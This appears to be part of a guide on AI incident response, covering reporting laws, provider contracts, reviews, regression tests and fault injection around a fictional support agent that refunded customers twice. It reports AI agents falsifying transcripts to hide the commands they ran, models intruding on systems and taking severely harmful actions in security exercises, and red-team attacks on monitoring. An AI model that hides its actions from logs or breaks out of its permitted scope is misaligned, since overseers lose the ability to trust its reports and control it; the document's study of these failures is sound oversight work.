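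### Reporting duties

Separate laws determine when a company must report to an authority. The table covers the main duties in the EU AI Act, two US state laws on advanced models, two data-breach laws and the US rules for medical devices.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice, with the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in products |
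| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |
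| EU data protection regulation, Articles 33 and 34 | Company that controls the data, to the data protection authority; also to the people affected if the risk to them is high | Security breach that leads to loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible; people without undue delay | In force |
| California data-breach law | Business that owns or licenses the data, to affected residents | Unauthorised acquisition of certain unencrypted personal data | 30 days after discovery, with limited exceptions | In force |
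| US medical device rules, 21 CFR Part 803 | Manufacturer, to the Food and Drug Administration; hospitals have separate duties | Device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health | In force |

The EU has already moved its dates once, so a company should check the current text before relying on any row. Separately, the EU requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

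California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it does not apply to the retailer. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or injury resulting from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and the second is death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely.

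The double refunds trigger none of the duties in the table. If the agent emailed one customer's address to another, the retailer would have to assess whether the EU breach rules required a report. Those rules would require it to document the breach even if the risk was too low to require a report. On the published facts, the false tip to the Philadelphia police matches none of California's four kinds of incident. Laws on frontier models are aimed at disasters, so companies can often choose whether to tell the people affected by smaller failures.

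Most of these deadlines run from the moment a company learns of an incident, so they put little pressure on it to look for incidents. If a 72-hour rule had applied to the false tip, the nine days Anthropic took to give notice after discovering it would have been too long, but the 72 days before discovery would not have counted. Under a 15-day rule, the notice would have been on time. A response team should record when it first had reason to believe an incident had occurred, and who knew, because a regulator may later dispute when the period began.

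### What deployers need from providers

A deployer may be unable to identify the people affected without its provider's help. Suppose the provider sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers for a day, as Anthropic did in August 2025. The retailer makes 240,000 model calls a day, so about 1,920 would be affected. The retailer would see nothing unusual in its traces except perhaps some poor answers. The provider knows which requests went where, but not which customer was behind each one. The retailer and provider can identify the customers only by matching request identifiers that both have kept.

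A contract should settle the following points before anything goes wrong:

- The provider reports faults that may have changed the deployer's outputs, as well as security breaches. A definition limited to unauthorised access would exclude the routing error.
- It does so early enough for the deployer to meet its own deadlines. A deployer with 72 hours to report might ask for notice within 24.
- The notice gives the start and end times, the model versions and the affected request identifiers.
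- On request, the provider suspends deletion of the relevant logs.
- Each company names a contact who can answer at night and at weekends.
- The deployer may pass on what it learns to regulators and to the people affected, despite any confidentiality clause.

EU data protection law already requires a company that processes data on another's behalf to report a breach without undue delay, but it sets no deadline in hours and covers only personal data. In the other direction, the EU AI Act will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system to inform the provider immediately.

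The contract should also assign responsibility for each safeguard. In July, Anthropic attributed the internet access in its tests to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In August, it said it had since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to commit to written practices, including live monitoring that alerts a person when a run leaves its permitted scope.

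A small retailer has little power to change a large provider's standard terms, but it can compare terms before choosing a provider and ask whether a more expensive plan includes incident notices. It can also store the provider's request identifier with every model call.

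## Reviewing the incident and rehearsing the next one

The fictional retailer has restored m-57, corrected the customer notes and recovered most of the duplicate payments. It still has no agreed explanation for why the agent paid twice or why staff took almost 19 hours to notice. A post-incident review provides that explanation, which someone who wasn't there should be able to check.

### What a checkable review contains

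Every line of the timeline should point to a log entry, preferably in a system the agent can't write to. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, some agents learned to run one command while their transcripts showed another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found such false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though all were small in scale. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that companies should treat the software that records and displays transcripts as critical to security.

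The review should list contributing factors, since looking for one root cause would have missed half of what went wrong in m-58. For each important decision, it should use messages and alerts from that hour to show what the person making it knew, because the right choice looks obvious once everyone knows the outcome. It should also list missing evidence and give each action an owner and a date.

A half-page review of the double refunds might read:

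| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | 134 duplicate refunds, worth $6,030; 134 misleading customer notes |
| Timeline, 13 May | 14:00: release m-58 goes live (deployment log 412). 14:20: first duplicate (payment p-731) |
| Timeline, 14 May | 09:00: rule on equal refunds goes into service (deployment log 415). 09:10: rule flags order 5518 (alert 88). 10:30: staff approval replaces automatic refunds (settings log 1207). 11:30: m-57 returns (deployment log 416) |
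| Contributing factors | The harness dropped older tool results, and the new instructions omitted the order lookup; only the two together raised duplicates in replay from 5% to 30%. The refund tool accepted two payments for one item. Release tests had no long conversation with a refund. Before 14 May, no check compared refunds on the same order |
| Decision at 09:50 | The engineer on duty left automatic refunds on until 10:30. Known: losses of about $300 an hour, starting soon after m-58. Unknown: which change was at fault, and whether an attacker was involved. Cost of waiting: about $200 |
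| Missing evidence | The harness did not log what it dropped, so engineers inferred the reason from its code. No record shows who approved removing the lookup |
| Actions | Release m-59, with all three repairs: engineering lead, 19 May. Long refund conversations in the release tests: test lead, 22 May. A log of everything the harness drops: engineering lead, 29 May. A decision on the 34 payments that the payment company would not reverse: support lead, 29 May |

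An outsider can compare the 134 refunds with the payment company's own list, repeat the replays, and ask in June to see the new tests, but could not check an action such as "take more care with releases".

### Blame and accountability

In a blameless review, nobody is punished for an honest mistake, because the team needs people to explain what happened. The engineer who removed the lookup knows why that seemed safe. If speaking up could cost them a bonus, the team may never learn that, for example, a manager had demanded a large cut in token costs. Punishing the engineer also wouldn't stop the refund tool from paying twice.

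But customers and colleagues may reasonably want someone to answer for the damage, and a blameless review can protect a senior manager who ignored warnings. The retailer can address much of this concern by naming roles in the review and holding the people in them responsible for the agreed actions. If the test lead hasn't added any long conversations by 22 May, criticism would be fairer than it would be for the original mistake, because the test lead knew about the risk and had time to act. A separate disciplinary process should deal with anyone who edited logs or knowingly bypassed a safeguard, so that staff can still speak freely in the review.

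### Internal and independent review

Internal reviewers know the system and can start the same day, but they may be judging their own decisions. Outside reviewers are more credible, although they can examine only what the company shows them.

METR's review of Anthropic's 2026 incidents has unusually broad terms. In September, Anthropic said METR would investigate all four intrusions, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Staff had already found the fourth intrusion while preparing for the review.

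The eight weeks after the announcement ended on 4 November. By early December, METR had apparently published no findings on these incidents, so the review can't yet confirm or correct Anthropic's account. The wait is not in itself a bad sign. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months, and wants reviewers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

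METR has finished other reviews, on quite different terms:

| Subject of review, 2026 | What the reviewers saw | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident, August | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, over six days on site | Redact non-public information |
| Part of Anthropic's risk report, October | The internal report only | Redact or veto; it redacted nothing |
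| AI's effect on research at Anthropic, November | Non-public evidence, much of it open to several interpretations | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The OpenAI review is the only one of these that concerns an incident. OpenAI offered the reviewers two days on site and invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and noted what was missing. It set the period and agreed to seven questions, all about the agents' behaviour. According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary, the review did not cover the safeguards, the extent of the compromise, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Readers can therefore learn in detail what the agents did, but not whether the fixes are likely to work. The reviewers also could not run the internal model behind most of the activity, and they had to leave much of the reading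 to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. Its need for future access is a subtler problem, because a company that invites its own reviewers can decline to invite them again. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Government air-accident investigators don't have this problem because they don't need an invitation from the airline.

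Reviewers can partly remedy this by telling readers what the company removed, so that readers can decide how much to discount the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating how much Anthropic had redacted, and includes a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

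The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) handled the incident in its own tests differently. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute first published an incident report, then its security changes, and then, on 23 October, an analysis of the model's behaviour. Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. The two analyses are a useful check on each other, but both organisations had something at stake, because the institute had run the tests and Anthropic had built the model.

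The retailer doesn't need an outside investigator for a $6,000 loss. An engineer from another team could pick ten entries from the timeline and look for evidence supporting each one. The case for an outside investigator is much stronger if someone was injured, if senior managers' decisions are in question, or if the company has already withdrawn one account of the incident.

### Turning the failure into a lasting test

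A regression test repeats an old failure against each new release. For the double refunds, engineers can build one in four steps.

The engineers first cut the conversation about order 5518 to a minimal case. They remove one part at a time and replay the rest about 40 times. If the failure rate stays the same, the removed part didn't matter. The minimal case probably contains a refund, enough later text to make the harness drop the refund's result, and a message in which the customer mentions the refund again. The engineers then replace the customer's details with invented ones so they can keep the test after the original transcript expires.

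Next they write variants that change the amount, product, language and conversation length, and one in which the repeated action is an email. They also need a case where two refunds are correct, such as two identical shirts returned separately, because otherwise a release that always refused a second refund would pass.

The third step is to set a pass threshold. The refund tool is ordinary code and should always reject a duplicate, so a single duplicate payment in the simulated payment system blocks the release. The model's requests need a looser limit, because even m-57 requests a second payment in 5% of replays. Suppose the team runs 40 replays and blocks any release with six or more duplicate requests.

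| True rate of duplicate requests | Chance that the release passes |
|---|---|
| 5%, like m-57 | 98.6% |
| 15% | 43% |
| 30%, like m-58 | 0.9% |

With one replay instead of 40, m-58 would have had a 70% chance of passing. The middle row shows that 40 replays are too few to reliably catch a milder fault.

The last step is to decide when to retire the test. If the team collects 50 tests with a 1.4% false-alarm rate each, and their errors are independent, about half of all healthy releases will fail at least one. Rerunning a failed test on fresh replays removes most of these false alarms, but the team still has to keep the list manageable. They can retire a test when the component it covers no longer exists, or when a broader test catches the same fault. A year without a failure is a poor reason to retire a test, because it may be stopping engineers from bringing the fault back. Before deciding,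 the team can put the old fault into a copy of the system. If the test still passes, it no longer detects the fault, and they should repair or replace it.

#### A fix that fits only one case

Suppose an engineer had responded to the failure by making the harness keep old tool results until a conversation reaches 12,000 tokens. The test on order 5518 would now pass, because the model's input in that case was about 8,000 tokens, and the team would wrongly believe the fault was fixed. A conversation of 13,000 tokens would still lose the result of the first refund and lead to duplicate requests 30% of the time. The team can catch this by testing variants of the original case, especially if the person who writes the fix hasn't seen all of them.

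A fix can also be too narrow because the diagnosis was wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* gives the example of a filter that blocks certain text patterns. If a model is deliberately working around its limits, it will find another wording, so the developer needs a stronger and more expensive remedy.

#### Whether such tests prevent recurrence

Anthropic built tests that recreate parts of real intrusions involving its models, including a security exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in those incidents, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs of that exercise. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30% of runs, so the tests can distinguish between models.

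These results don't show that testing caused the improvement. Anthropic suspects that changes in training caused it, but found no single root cause. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on a real network. The rules that AIR's agents wrote for themselves eliminated repeat incidents, but only on the same set of tasks.

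No published study seems to have compared how often failures return in products with and without regression tests. The main argument for the tests is that they add little work. Once a team has investigated a failure, it can run 40 replays per release to catch the same fault if it comes back.

### Learning from other companies' failures

The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists the malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 published as incident 1628. It attaches 16 reports to that incident and four to incident 1633, which covers the UK institute's tests. These counts reflect how much people wrote about an incident, so they are a poor guide to its severity. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. AI Investigations' *Open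 resources for investigating AI incidents* points out that the framework doesn't cover how to establish the facts being reported.

Both help researchers and governments count incidents and see which industries they affect. Engineers need more technical detail: the versions involved, the input the model received, the condition that triggered the failure, the checks that missed it, and the repair. Another retailer reading an entry titled "Support agent reportedly paid customers twice" would learn that this can happen, but not that it should check whether its own harness drops tool results from long conversations.

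*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points to the formal reporting systems of aviation, healthcare and industrial operations. Their records let investigators look for the causes of a single incident and for patterns across many.

A few AI companies have shared material that engineers can use. Anthropic published the full transcript of the package incident and based one of its tests partly on the attack chain in OpenAI's incident. The retailer could share its minimal case, the triggering condition and the repair in two pages without exposing any customer. But it has little reason to do so, since most of the benefit would go to its competitors.

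### Rehearsing the response

A discussion exercise is the easiest kind of rehearsal to run. For 90 minutes, someone reads out alerts and messages in the order they would arrive, and the people who would respond describe what they would do and on whose authority. The organiser can add complications, such as a payments lead who is on a flight or a provider whose emergency number nobody answers. The exercise can reveal serious gaps, such as two people each assuming that the other would switch off refunds, but it can't show whether the switch works.

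#### Injecting faults

In fault injection, a team causes a fault on purpose and watches how the agent and the staff respond. The retailer would use test orders and set each fault to end automatically, so that it can't reach a customer.

| Fault | How to inject it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| False tool result | The refund tool reports success but pays nothing | The nightly match finds the missing payment |
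| Stale retrieval | The search step returns last year's returns policy | The harness rejects the document as out of date |
| Changed model | Test conversations go to the fallback model without notice | The fixed test prompts raise an alert |
| Missing monitor data | The hourly refund count stops arriving | The cut-off holds refunds and alerts the engineer on duty |

The ToolMaze benchmark offers one way to choose more faults to rehearse. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes its failures as either explicit or implicit, and either temporary or permanent. A timeout that clears on the second attempt is explicit and temporary. An out-of-date policy that stays in the index is permanent, and it is implicit because no error message prompts the agent to look elsewhere.

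*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, July 2026) ran agents with real tools and recorded every tool response, then reran them with one response altered by one of 12 types of fault. During the rerun, the system reused the recorded responses for matching calls and switched to live tools once the agent departed from its original path. Across 120 scenarios, the best of five agents passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong result.

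For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the success rate on timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. With stale data, it succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whichever remedy the researchers tried. Retries wouldn't help there because a second request to a stale source returns the same stale value. If the scenarios were spread evenly, there were only about ten for each type of fault, so the percentages are rough.

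Asking an agent to reflect on its own mistakes is also a weak protection. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that reflection alone doesn't make recovery reliable, and recommends a monitor that bases recovery decisions on the tools' actual outputs. In an earlier benchmark, *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) found that an agent that criticises its own attempts was less robust under a combination of stresses than a simpler one that alternates between reasoning and acting.

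Test results depend heavily on which faults an agent encounters, so a team comparing two releases should expose both to the same faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) compares recovery methods this way, with the tasks, fault schedule and success criteria set in advance.

People who build defences tend to test them against faults they have already thought of. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Later that year, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Each exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities. The retailer could give an engineer from another team one day to try to get a duplicate refund past its checks on a test order.

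#### Timing a restore

For a restore drill, staff pick a past moment and rebuild the customer notes as they stood then, in a separate environment so that the drill can't overwrite live data. They time the restore from the request until m-57 can read the restored notes and a sample of them matches the traces.

Suppose the drill takes six and a half hours, including two to copy the data and three to find someone with access to the backup account. To meet its four-hour target, the retailer needs a second person with access more than it needs faster storage. Staff should run the next drill on a day when the usual expert is away.

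#### Testing the stop control on the live system

A stop control that works on a test system may fail in production, where calls are already under way and other agents have their own permissions. The retailer should therefore test it on the live system at a quiet hour, after warning the support staff.

Staff start 20 test conversations, timed so that some refunds are waiting in the queue and others have already gone to the payment company. They give the stop order, then watch the payment company's records for an hour. No refund should start after the order, and each one already under way should appear on a list for staff to check. A 15-minute hold at that time of day would delay at most ten customers. Even if none of the 20 refunds wrongly gets through, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so staff need to repeat the test after one success.

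### Measuring readiness

Five measures cover most of what a company would want to know about its response. At the retailer, they come out as follows:

| Measure | Definition | Double refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first failure to the alert or complaint that staff acted on | 18 hours 50 minutes |
| Time to contain | From that alert to the last harmful action | 1 hour 20 minutes |
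| Time to restore | From that alert to acceptable behaviour and data | 2 hours 20 minutes for the agent; 15 days for the payments, if staff meet their deadline |
| Share of damage reversed | Damage repaired, divided by all damage | 100 of 134 payments, or 75% |
| Share first reported by outsiders | Incidents that customers or others noticed first, divided by all incidents | None of one |

Time to detect covers only the failures that someone eventually found, so a company that never searches its old transcripts can have an excellent average. Searching harder may make the average worse. Anthropic's average rose when it found its fourth intrusion after about seven months, because its search had improved.

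Slow containment can also go unnoticed when detection is fast. In an OpenAI case that Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company can shorten its containment time by turning everything off at the first alarm, so it should report that time alongside the harm caused by false stops.

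Time to restore depends on what the team counts as restored. If it stops measuring when m-57 returns, it can report 2 hours 20 minutes even though false notes are still misleading the agent.

The reported share of damage reversed depends on how much of the damage the team found. In the five-day version of the failure, suppose staff find 720 of the 800 wrong refunds and recover 540. They could report recovering 75%, which is the share of the refunds they found, but they recovered only 67.5% of all the wrong refunds. The measure also counts a leaked address the same as a $45 overpayment unless the team reports different kinds of harm separately.

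A low share of incidents reported by outsiders usually suggests good monitoring, but it can also mean that outsiders couldn't see the failures or had nowhere to report them. For example, no outsider reported Anthropic's first three intrusions. If a company adds a complaint button, the share may rise even though its monitoring hasn't changed.

Averages are especially unreliable when there are few incidents. If three failures took one hour, two hours and 60 days to detect, the mean is about 20 days and the median is two hours, and neither represents all three. A company with so few incidents should list the detection time for each.
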